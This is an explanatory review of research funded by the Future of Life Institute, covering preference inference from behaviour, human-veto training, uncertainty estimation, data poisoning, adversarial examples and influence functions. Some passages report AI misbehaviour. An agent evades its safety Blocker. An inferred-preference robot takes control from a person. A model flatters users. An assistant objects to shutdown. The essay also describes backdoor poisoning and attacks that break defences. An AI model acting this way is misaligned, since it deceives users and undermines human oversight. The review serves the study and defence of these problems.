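Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the difficulty is general. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour. Even an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation can't identify the reward function from this alone, because any reward function would produce exactly that behaviour when paired with the right planner. Watching the person for longer therefore can't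 help.

Alice's walk, for instance, has these explanations:

- She wants nothing, and would walk this way whatever her goals were.
- She wants to take exactly the steps she takes, and plans perfectly.
- She hates every step she takes, and always picks the worst option.

A fourth explanation reverses both halves of the sensible one. In this one, Alice wants the opposite of what she seems to want, but plans so perversely that her actions work against it.

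All of these sound absurd, but Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, doesn't rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. An explanation that fits can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour, because the explanation is enough to compute the behaviour. The three explanations in the list each add only a line or two of code to that description, so they are among the simplest possible. The reversed explanation differs from the sensible one by two minus signs, so simplicity can't separate those two either.

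The sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, though the researchers offer this as a conjecture and have not proved it. The sensible explanation would have to specify how strongly each bias acts, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as rational, but cultures and individuals disagree about that, and a person may change their mind after hearing an argument. The conjecture also assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one in which the right answer is the shortest program.

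A machine that assumes nothing about how people plan can't rule out causing at least half the largest loss it could cause. The paper's funding note doesn't mention FLI, so this result is a criticism from colleagues (Armstrong worked at the same Oxford institute as Evans) and not a grant output.

### What the objection leaves standing

Evans's program does reach sensible answers, because its settings allow only planners who tend to choose what they want. This excludes the perverse Alice from the start. Armstrong and Mindermann call such restrictions normative assumptions, beliefs about what is reasonable that can't be learned from observation. They point out that people constantly judge one another's lapses and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions. They hoped that a few assumptions would be enough, and thought it promising to start with a nearly rational planner and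 adjust it until it fits the behaviour.

They also considered some simpler fixes. Limiting how complicated a person's wants may be still allows an Alice who wants nothing, and limiting how complicated the planner may be still allows a planner that always picks the best step or one that always picks the worst.

So the theorem shows that part of the Oxford method's answer comes from its designers, though it doesn't refute the method. If they fix k at 3 instead of 1, the same walk implies that the cafe is worth between 1.9 and 7 times as much to Alice as doughnuts. Evans and colleagues reduced this problem by having the program infer k as well, but it could only consider the kinds of bias they had thought to include.

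A wrong assumption matters more when the machine can act on it. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that a robot serving an irrational person's inferred preferences has a reason to take control away from that person. For example, an assistant that was sure Alice preferred the cafe could score well by locking the doughnut shop.

Later researchers have studied specific ways the model of the human can be wrong. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues including Stuart Russell (2026), considers a person who is still learning the task. A beginner at chess loses pieces without wanting to, but an observer who assumes the beginner is competent will think the losses were intended. The paper models the person either as a learner whose average shortfall shrinks to zero over time, or as one whose choices settle into the same exponential pattern that Evans used.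 In each case, it proves guarantees for some methods of inferring preferences and shows that other guarantees are impossible.

### Looking past behaviour

Another reply is to use evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who calls with a strong hand. She may want the money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and be judging her chances by his confidence. She calls in either case, but an observer who could see her reasoning could tell which explanation was right. With a real brain, though, the observer would first have to know what its signals represent.

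Kaj Sotala took a psychological approach, with a grant of $20,000. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that a preference only records choices and omits the reasons behind them. In one experiment, young children get the treats on whichever tray they don't point to. Three-year-olds often point to the larger pile, and so get the smaller one, even though they understand the rule. This doesn't mean they want fewer treats. Sotala proposes that a person's values are concepts the person has come to associate with good or bad feelings by encountering them in rewarding or unpleasant situations. A machine could map those concepts and feelings to predict what the person would think of something new.

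Sotala thought the idea was too vague to make new predictions and didn't fully explain why people act against their own deeper wishes, which is the case that matters most here. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, reports that the grant was also meant to fund deep-learning experiments on moral concepts, but the page lists no results from them. Creighton (2019), in *How Can AI Systems Understand Human Values?*, reports that Sotala had since moved to a model that treats a person as a collection of interacting agents.

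Long Ouyang's project, which received $99,750, was about people who are trying to be understood. In program synthesis, a user gives a few examples and the computer writes a program that fits them. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Long Ouyang*, reprints the complaint that such tools are "truthful rather than helpful". For example, a tool asked for a word that starts with the letter a may answer "a".

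Ouyang's remedy was to ask why the user chose those examples. Suppose a user offers A, AAA and AAAAA. Both "any number of As" and "an odd number of As" fit. If the user picks at random from strings of up to five letters, five strings fit the first rule and three fit the second. The chance of getting these three examples in this order is (1/5)³ = 1/125 under the first rule and (1/3)³ = 1/27 under the second, so the examples favour the odd rule by more than four to one. People make this kind of inference without effort. Davey (2017), in *How to Design AIs That Understand What Humans Want*, gives an everyday example in which a professor says she liked "some parts" of a student's paper.

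*Bayesian Inference of Regular Expressions from Human-Generated Example Strings* (Ouyang, 2018) applied the idea to regular expressions, which programmers use to describe patterns in text. The examples came from an earlier study, *Pedagogical learning* (2017), in which online workers taught four patterns to an imagined friend. Some taught well, but one gave only "tjbuss" to convey that a string must end in s. Human learners recovered the intended pattern in 48% of cases. Ouyang's program had the right pattern among its ten best guesses 92% of the time where most human learners succeeded, and 80% of the time where most failed. The comparison isn't quite fair to the humans, who also considered other kinds of rules, such as that the string must name a mammal. Kumar lists no publications under the grant, but both papers follow its plan closely.

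Language models can now attempt the same task. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026), a model proposes a pattern, and a checking program that has the correct answer returns examples the pattern gets wrong until the model succeeds. This is easier in one respect than what Ouyang attempted, because an ordinary user has no such checker and may not notice that the system has inferred the wrong pattern.

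### A person with a veto

Evans's team also tried a method in which an overseer only has to recognise what is unacceptable, so nobody has to infer a full set of preferences. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an attempt to have an agent learn by trial and error without ever making a catastrophic error. Its funding note lists the same FLI grant as the first preference paper.

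A person watched the agent play a slowed-down video game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to do something forbidden, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it oversaw all of the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. In each game tested, an agent with no oversight caused more than 10,000 forbidden outcomes.

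| Game | Forbidden outcome | With human, then Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 per frame, down from 0.005 |

Agents that lost points for forbidden actions but weren't blocked from taking them never stopped completely. In Pong the cause was forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten, so from time to time it had to relearn to avoid the move. The Pong Blocker, by contrast, worked on every agent the team tried, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

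Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment lets the player repeat an easy level and score more. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it, in a position that looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data. The human overseer had also made labelling mistakes, which the Blocker had copied. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the Blocker, and the death rate fell to a twentieth of what it had been.

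The greatest obstacle is labour. The time a person must spend is

time per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. But an agent that has learned to avoid the forbidden zone attempts a catastrophe only once in about 100,000 observations. Starting with such an agent would have taken 110 days of continuous watching, because the person would have had to wait much longer to see each attempt. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year, and concluded that their version would not scale.

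Robotics researchers took up the problem. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) presents the Oxford experiments as a recent example of learning from interventions, and *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) cites them. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning program decides when to interrupt a physical robot, what it should do instead and when to give back control, while a person stays ready to take over in an emergency. This program's role is close to the Blocker's, but the paper's account of the field starts with DAgger, an older method that asks an expert what to do in the situations a learner's own actions lead to. Human takeover would very likely be common in robotics even without the grant.

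Paul Christiano's $50,000 project generalised what the Blocker does. *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) describes a system that does what a human operator would have told it to do if consulted, so that people needn't approve every decision. Christiano identified two difficulties. The system may predict the operator wrongly and do harm, as the early Road Runner Blocker did, and the operator may not understand the decision well enough to have a useful opinion. The page lists no publications. Christiano and Evans both later worked on the second difficulty with other funding, including a separate FLI grant that began in 2018, according to Evans's *Curriculum Vitae*.

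### Training language models on human ratings

According to LLMpeople's *Long Ouyang*, an entry in a directory of AI researchers, Ouyang later led InstructGPT at OpenAI, an early language model trained to follow instructions with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard version, raters compare two answers, A and B, and a second model learns a score r for each so that

probability that a rater prefers A = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

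This is the rule Evans and colleagues used for a planner's mistakes, applied to a choice between two options. It assumes that raters usually pick the better option and sometimes err at random. If 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one, the flattering answer gets a score about 0.4 higher, and collecting more ratings only makes that estimate more precise. The method has no term for vanity or haste, so it records a weakness that raters share as a preference.

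This happened with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update because it flattered users too much, and explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. A user who enjoys praise now and regrets relying on it later is much like Alice at the shop door.

But RLHF has a milder form of the same problem. A rater is asked to judge quality, usually with written guidelines and time to think, whereas Alice was only trying to get lunch. By 2026 developers were also training models on mathematics and programming tasks, where a computer can check the answer and raters' preferences don't matter. Many also write down principles for how a model should behave and train it to follow them. Those principles are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but outsiders can at least argue with them because they are in writing.

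Language models also learn from an enormous amount of text in which people explain, excuse and criticise one another's behaviour, so unlike the programs of 2015, they don't need a programmer to tell them about temptation. The text contains some of the shared assumptions that can't be learned from behaviour alone, along with people's disagreements about them. A model can produce several plausible explanations for why someone went to a party instead of cleaning the house, but these give us no more proof than Evans had of which one is right.

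## Learning systems that notice when they may be wrong

Ordinary classifiers are bad at detecting inputs that are unlike their training data. A program that recognises handwritten digits gives each of the ten digits a score, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. If the program is shown a capital B and scores 8 five points above each of the other nine digits, the standard formula gives 8 a probability of e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 94%. This means only that 8 fits better than the other digits, because the formula assumes that the picture is a digit.

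Percy Liang's group at Stanford argued that a low average error isn't enough. In *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*, a talk at an FLI workshop (Liang, Steinhardt and Khani, 2017), they considered a model that is wrong on 1% of inputs. An agent that searches for the highest predicted reward, or an attacker who searches for mistakes, may end up on those inputs most of the time. The group therefore worked on estimating a model's error on unlabelled data and on building models that can answer "don't know".

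### Measuring error without an answer key

Engineers usually measure error by comparing predictions with labels that people supplied, but after a distribution shift there may be no labels for the new data. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, showed that engineers can use agreement between independent predictions instead of labels to estimate error.

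They assume that each input splits into three "views" that are independent once the correct label is fixed. For a video that may show a dog, the views might be the picture, the sound and the caption. If the video shows a dog, a misleading picture must not make a misleading caption more likely.

The simplest case has a yes-or-no label and three classifiers, A, B and C, each equally accurate on both answers. For any two of them, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement equals (2p − 1)(2q − 1), where p and q are their accuracies. Suppose that on unlabelled videos A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%. The differences are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If a is A's accuracy, then

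(2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

so 2a − 1 = 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C, though nobody has labelled a single video.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would make A right only 10% of the time. Steinhardt and Liang's general method has the same ambiguity. If people swapped the meanings of 0 and 1 after training, the change could not be detected from unlabelled images, so the researchers have to assume that the model is better aligned with the true labels than with any swapped version. The method also fails if a view carries no information. For example, if C only guesses, the calculation becomes 0/0.

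Statisticians had used this idea since 1979 for predictions that are either right or wrong. Steinhardt and Liang extended it to the measures engineers need for training, which also penalise misplaced confidence. They proved that the number of unlabelled examples required depends on the number of categories, not on the number of adjustable values in the model. The new data needn't resemble the training data.

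They tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They built each test image by interleaving pixels from three pictures of the same digit, which guaranteed independence, and then distorted the brightness. The estimates stayed close to the true error even under heavy distortion. Retraining on the unlabelled images made the model worse when the distortion was slight but much better when it was strong.

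Real data seldom comes in three independent parts. For example, people write a 4 in more than one way, and the style they choose affects every part of the image. The method can allow for such subtypes if the views are independent within each one. But if three views always fail together, they also always agree, and the calculation above would give all three an accuracy of 100%. Steinhardt and Liang left open how dependent the views can be before an estimate becomes unreliable. The Future of Life Institute lists the paper among the program's results.

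### Answering only when every model agrees

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, describe a program that answers only if every model that fits all the training examples gives the same answer. If the true model is among them, that answer must be correct. When the models disagree, the program says "don't know". To motivate this rule, they give the example of someone asking a computer how many painkillers to take, where "don't know" is much better than a wrong number.

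They applied the rule to translating questions into symbols that a database can use. They assumed that each word always contributes the same symbols, or none, and that a question's translation is the sum of these contributions. Suppose the program has three examples:

| Question | Translation |
|---|---|
| cities in Iowa | city, IA |
| cities in Ohio | city, OH |
| area of Iowa | area, IA |

IA must come from "Iowa" and OH from "Ohio". But the symbol for city could come from "cities" or from "in", and the symbol for area from "area" or from "of", so four models fit the training examples. All four translate "area of Ohio" as area, OH, and the program gives that answer. If a user types "area Ohio", two models give area, OH and the other two give just OH, so the program answers "don't know".

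The program can reach the same result by addition and subtraction, without having to match each word to its meaning. "Cities in Ohio" minus "cities in Iowa" plus "area of Iowa" gives "area of Ohio", and applying the same steps to the translations gives area, OH.

A realistic problem has far too many models to check one by one. Khani and colleagues let words contribute fractions of a symbol, which makes the set of models continuous, and proved that checking two suitably random models from it is enough. If any two models in the set disagree about a question, the random pair will disagree with probability 1, much as two random points on a slope are never at the same height. Allowing fractions adds models to the set, so the program abstains more often, but its answers remain correct.

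The team tested the program on GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions about US geography, using 600 for training and 280 for testing. The program fully translated 59% of the test questions, and every answer it gave was right. The best system of the time scored 91.1% but had no guarantee of correctness. The real questions violated the theorem's assumption about words, so the theorem did not guarantee that all of the program's answers would be right. The paper counts as a grant output because its acknowledgements thank FLI for a research award.

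The guarantee depends on which models the designers allow. If the set is too narrow to include the correct model, its models can all give the same wrong answer. A very broad set will nearly always include a model that gives a different answer from the others, so the program will hardly ever answer.

### Rare patterns and new categories

Thomas Dietterich's team at Oregon State University worked on what it called "unknown unknowns", things a system's designers never thought to include. An anomaly detector gives each input a score for how unusual it is. Its users need to know how much normal data it requires and what score should trigger an alarm.

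"Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection", a 2016 paper that the Future of Life Institute lists under this project, is about how much data an anomaly detector needs. The detector flags an input if it matches a pattern that few normal inputs match, such as a hot engine with the fan off. Its estimates of how often each pattern occurs must all be accurate at once, or a common pattern may look rare by chance. By a standard calculation, about 53,000 examples are enough to estimate the frequencies of 1,000 patterns to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence in all of them together. A million patterns need only about 88,000 examples, but halving the margin of error quadruples the number needed.

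In 2018 Si Liu, Dietterich and colleagues showed how to set the alarm threshold for a detector of categories that were missing from the training data. Their method requires a clean sample of known categories, an unlabelled mixture that also contains new ones, and an upper limit on the share of new items in the mixture. Suppose that share is 10%, and that at some threshold 5% of the clean sample and 13% of the mixture trigger the alarm. If p is the share of new items that trigger it, then 0.13 = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × p, so the detector catches 85% of them. Engineers who want to catch 95% can lower the threshold until the same calculation gives 95%, but this causes more false alarms. If they overestimate the share of new items, the calculation underestimates how many the detector catches, so they set the threshold lower than necessary. The method doesn't work if the detector gives new categories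 the same scores as known ones.

Dietterich also proposed extending conformal prediction, a method that produces a set of possible labels instead of one. For example, a program might measure how badly the correct label fits each of 99 known examples. For a new input, it then discards any label that fits worse than 95 or more of those did. The remaining set will include the true label at least 95% of the time, and a large set indicates that the prediction is uncertain. This works only if new inputs come from the same source as the known examples. The team planned to add anomaly scores to deal with inputs that don't.

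### Preparing for the worst case

Brian Ziebart, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, treated prediction as a game against an imaginary opponent. The opponent chooses how labels depend on inputs and tries to make the predictions as bad as possible, but its choice must match statistics measured from the training data. Where training data is plentiful, the opponent has little freedom, so predictions can be made with confidence. Where data is scarce, the opponent can choose almost any labels, so the best prediction is close to a guess.

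Anqi Liu and Ziebart had published a version for classification in 2014, before the grant. If an ordinary model's score for "yes" is 4, it gives "yes" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%. Liu and Ziebart's version first multiplies the score by the ratio of how common such inputs were in training to how common they are in use. If they were ten times rarer in training, the score falls to 0.4 and the probability to 60%. "Robust Covariate Shift Regression", a 2016 paper listed by the Future of Life Institute, applies the approach to predicting numbers.

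This directly addresses Ziebart's complaint that models become overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. However, it requires estimating the ratio, which is hard for images or text because almost every input is unlike every other. The system becomes needlessly unsure if the estimate is too low and overconfident again if it is too high.

Stefano Ermon's project at Stanford studied errors in calculating probabilities. A self-driving car that estimates whether a pedestrian will cross has to add up an enormous number of possible situations, and fast methods often give no limit on how wrong the answer may be. One remedy is to add random parity constraints, each of which requires an even (or odd) number of "yes" values among some randomly chosen variables and so rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. If ten constraints leave about one possibility, there were probably about 2¹⁰, or 1,024,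 to begin with. Repeating the test gives an estimate with a known margin of error and a known chance of failure. Constraints on more variables halve the possibilities more reliably but are harder for a computer to solve. FLI's list includes a 2016 paper on reducing this tradeoff and three others from Ermon's group on sampling and inference.

### False training data

Anyone who can open an account with an online service may be able to add false examples to its training data. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated how much damage this can do. In their model, the attacker knows the clean data and the defender's method, and adds false examples equal in number to a fraction ε of the clean ones. The defender deletes examples that lie too far from the centre of their category and trains on the rest.

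Testing this defence against known attacks can't rule out a stronger one, so the researchers looked for an upper limit on the defender's loss that covers every attack. For any model, they add its average loss on the clean data to ε times its loss on the worst false example that the filter would let through. This sum is an upper limit because the defender will find a model that does at least this well. A program lowers the limit by repeatedly finding the worst false example and adjusting the model to reduce its loss on that example. The examples it collects also form a real attack, which shows how close the limit is to the loss an attacker could actually cause.

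| Task | False data added | Highest error, filter given true centres | Highest error, filter estimating centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling 1 from 7 | 30% | 4% | 40% |
| Telling dogs from fish | 30% | 4% | 22% |
| Judging film reviews | 3% | 23%, up from 12% | Not tested |

These are errors under the attacks the team ran. With the true centres, the certified limits on error for the two image tasks were 7% and 10%. The reviews were easier to attack because they contained almost 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant, which gave the attacker many ways to make harmful examples that did not look unusual. A real defender must also estimate the centres from data that may include false examples. With 30% false data, the attacker could move the centres far enough for the filter to accept examples it should have rejected.

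The limits are approximate because they assume that the model does about as well on new data as on clean training data, and that the filter removes little important clean data. They also require a clean dataset, so they are useful for comparing defences at the design stage. They don't hold for neural networks. The acknowledgements list an FLI grant.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) reported attacks that get past filters of this kind. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) cites the Stanford paper but concerns a different kind of defence, which trains many classifiers on separate parts of the data and lets them vote. If each false example can affect only one of 50 classifiers and the vote is 35 to 15, nine false examples can't change the result, however the attacker designs them. The method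 also works for neural networks.

Benjamin Rubinstein's project at Melbourne planned software that would let engineers attack their own systems. The software would use optimisation to find the most damaging false training data or altered inputs. It would rely on automatic differentiation, which calculates how each small change affects a program's output. The Future of Life Institute lists no such software among the grant program's releases, but it does list a related 2016 paper on differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a result. Attacks that use these calculations, called gradients, have since become routine, but other researchers were developing them at the same time.

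### Altered images

Attackers can also make a classifier fail by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. Fuxin Li's project at Georgia Tech aimed to estimate when a network's prediction was unreliable, so that a robot wouldn't act on it. Li and a colleague later published a detector that looked for signs of manipulation in the network's internal signals. It could catch attacks made without the detector in mind, but an attacker who knows about a detector can search for a change that fools both it and the classifier. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten detection methods, including Li's, with attacks of this kind. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reports that they showed strong attacks could get past essentially all known detectors.

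Raghunathan and colleagues wanted to end this cycle with a certificate, a proof that no attack of a given size can succeed. Such a proof is easy for a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds the results. If the weights are 2, −1 and 3, and an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1, the total can change by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.6, so every such attack fails when the right answer leads by 0.7.

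In a neural network, the effect of a pixel depends on the other pixels, so the researchers needed an upper limit on the largest effect anywhere. Calculating the largest effect exactly would take too long, so they replaced that calculation with a semidefinite program, an easier problem whose solution is never below the true maximum. They then trained a small network to reduce this limit as well as its ordinary error.

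The network misclassified 4.2% of unaltered MNIST images. The certificate showed that no attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise this error rate above 35%, and the strongest attack the team tried raised it to about 16%. For networks trained in other ways, the certificate was too loose to be useful.

The team's next paper, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), lowered the limit for the same network to 20% by tracking how parts of the network vary together. It also certified a four-layer network that hadn't been trained for the purpose, with a limit of 18%. Each image took about 25 minutes. This paper is a grant output because it acknowledges an FLI award, but the first paper has no funding note, so its link to the grant is unconfirmed. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*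 (2020) cites both papers and examines how close such limits come to the true value.

Even a perfect certificate of this kind covers only small changes to pixels. The 2018 sequel points out that many successful attacks use changes that people can see but wouldn't find suspicious, and that an attacker can alter a text a great deal without changing its meaning.

### What carries over to large models

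These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Unfamiliar input is hard even to define for a language model trained on a large share of everything people have written. These models often fail on ordinary-looking questions by giving fluent answers when they lack the facts.

Agreement is still a useful sign of accuracy. In 2022 Christina Baek, Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues found that the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree on unlabelled data often predicts their accuracy after a distribution shift. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues had a language model answer the same question several times, grouped the answers by meaning and treated wide variation as a sign that the model might be wrong. Both methods resemble Steinhardt and Liang's but lack its guarantee because they don't have independent views, and a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it every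 time.

Strict unanimous prediction doesn't scale to large networks, because so many settings of a large network fit the same training data that some would disagree about almost any new question. Engineers can compare a few models and have the system abstain when they differ. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct when the models agree.

Liang's argument about choosing the right goal has lasted better. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued that language models guess partly because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a 10% chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. If a wrong answer lost three points, answering would raise a model's expected score only when it was more than 75% sure.

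Of the methods used in these projects, conformal prediction has probably carried over most directly to language models, though it is older than the grants. In 2024 Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto used it to remove doubtful claims from a language model's answer until the chance that all the remaining claims were correct reached a chosen level. Their guarantee still requires new questions to resemble those used to calibrate the method, the restriction Dietterich's team had hoped to remove.

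For large image classifiers, randomised smoothing has overtaken the semidefinite method. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the network's most common answer, so it works with any network without analysing the weights. Language models are harder to certify because users can type anything, and no certificate published by 2026 covers every possible input. Developers rely mainly on training, filters and testing, which, like Li's detector, can fail against attacks designed to get around them. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences for language models and broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

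The 2017 paper measured an attacker's strength as a share of the training data, and recent work on false training data also casts doubt on that measure. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents were enough to make a language model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a secret phrase. The number was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models had trained on far more text. A defence certified to tolerate 1% false data would be more than strong enough against this attack, but nobody has certified one for training a large language model.

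## Tools for explaining what a system did

Percy Liang's group at Stanford taught models to answer "don't know" and also looked for ways to explain the answers that models do give. In *Transparent and Interpretable AI* (Marquart 2018), an interview in FLI's series on the grants, Liang gives the example of a pedestrian who has some idea of what a human driver will do next but may have none about a car controlled by AI.

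*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) explains a model's predictions through its training data, by estimating how a prediction would change if one training example had been missing. Measuring the change directly requires retraining the model without that example, so testing 55,000 examples would take 55,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the change from the existing model. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s for small problems, such as one with 24 data points, and Koh and Liang made it fast enough for neural networks. They acknowledge a "Future of Life Research Award", so the paper is a grant output.

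### The formula, with four taxi rides

Suppose a training example z counts for slightly more than the others. The loss on one test example then changes at the rate

influence of z = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The last factor, ∇L(z), is the gradient of the training example's loss, which determines which way the example pulls the model. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained model. In directions where it curves steeply, even a small shift would raise the average loss considerably, so multiplying by the inverse of H makes the shift smaller. The first factor, ∇L(test), converts the shift in the model into a change in the test loss. Deleting one of n examples lowers its weight by 1/n, so the test loss changes by about −1/n times the influence.

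For example, a program predicts taxi fares as θ dollars per kilometre. It learns from two 1 km trips that cost $3 each and two 2 km trips that cost $6 each, but someone has typed one of the $6 fares as $1. The loss on a trip is half the squared error. The best θ is the sum of distance × fare divided by the sum of squared distances, which is 20/10 = 2. Without the typo, it would be 3.

The program therefore charges $2 for a new 1 km trip that should cost $3. The gradient for a trip is −distance × (fare − prediction), which is −1 × (3 − 2) = −1 for the new trip and −2 × (1 − 4) = 6 for the mistyped one. The Hessian is the average squared distance, 2.5. The influence of the mistyped trip is −(−1) × 6/2.5 = 2.4, so deleting it should lower the test loss by 2.4/4 = 0.6.

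| Trip deleted | Estimated change in test loss | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Either 1 km trip | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| 2 km, $6 | +0.40 | +0.89 |
| 2 km, $1 (typing error) | −0.60 | −0.50 |

The estimates correctly identify the only trip whose removal would help, but one of them is less than half the true size. The formula assumes that H stays the same when an example is deleted, but here each 2 km trip contributes 40% of H. In a dataset of thousands, a single example usually contributes much less, so this error is smaller.

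A network with a million adjustable numbers has a Hessian with a trillion entries, far too many to invert. Koh and Liang avoid writing it down. A computer can multiply the Hessian by a given list of numbers v without storing the whole table, and two methods use such products to approximate H⁻¹v. The conjugate gradient method improves a guess t until Ht is close to v. The other method starts from v and repeatedly calculates

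new estimate = v + (1 − H) × old estimate.

If H were the single number 0.5 and v were 1, the estimates would be 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the correct answer of 2. Each step can use the curvature from one randomly chosen training example. This makes the step quick but noisy, so the researchers averaged several runs. They calculated H⁻¹∇L(test) only once for each test example and could then combine it with the gradient of every training example.

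### Retraining, spam and hospital patients

To check the estimates, Koh and Liang took a simple classifier of handwritten digits and a test image it misclassified. They retrained the classifier without each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, one at a time, and the real changes closely matched the predicted ones. They then tried a neural network, which violated the theory's assumptions because its loss didn't have a single lowest point and training hadn't finished. After they added a small constant to the curvature, the predicted and real changes for the 100 most influential images still had a correlation of 0.86. But this network had only 2,616 adjustable numbers, so the result was weak evidence about large networks.

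The method also helped find mislabelled data. The researchers mislabelled 10% of 4,147 emails in a spam filter's training set and simulated a person checking the emails one by one. They ranked the emails by how much deleting each one would raise the loss on that same email. In the taxi data, this figure is 3.6 for the mistyped trip, 1.6 for the correct 2 km trip and 0.1 for each short one. Checking the highest-ranked emails first repaired the dataset with fewer checks than choosing emails at random or starting with those the model fitted worst.

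In another test, a model predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 24 children from its 20,000 training records, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then made wrong predictions about many other children. Its learned weights didn't reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. Influence estimates identified the four children as the cause, since they were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients on the list.

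An attacker can use the same calculation. The researchers used it to choose invisible changes to the training images of a classifier that distinguished dogs from fish. Altering one of the 1,800 training images reversed the prediction on 57% of the 591 test images they targeted, and altering ten reversed it on all but one. They retrained only the network's last layer, which made the attack easier to run.

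### Do the estimates hold for large networks?

In 2020, Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi reported that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. Accuracy also depended on the test example and how the researchers trained the network.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) replied that the estimates approximate something other than the effect of retraining without an example. Because training involves chance, training a deep network twice on identical data can produce noticeably different networks. An influence function instead estimates how the finished network would change if it no longer had to fit one example but had to keep its other predictions and its learned numbers close to what they were. The paper found that the estimates often match this quantity well, which is enough for finding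 mislabelled data but doesn't settle Koh and Liang's original question. A developer who wants to know whether a model would have behaved well without a certain document may still have to retrain it.

Researchers soon applied the method to text. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses Koh and Liang's formula and cites their paper for the proofs. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation of the Hessian that takes less computation. One test used an answer in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts mainly shared words with the answer. For the largest model, they shared its themes, such as an AI's wish to survive. The team also found that a text had nearly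 no influence if it stated the same fact as a model's answer but in the opposite order.

Grosse also co-wrote the 2022 reply. His team tested its approximation against the quantity defined there, not against full retraining, because nobody could retrain a 52-billion-parameter model for each document. In 2024 Zhe Li and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly on several language-model tasks, including finding harmful training data. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) measures how much a finished model changes when it is trained a little further. By that standard, influence functions gave stable but surprisingly inaccurate estimates.

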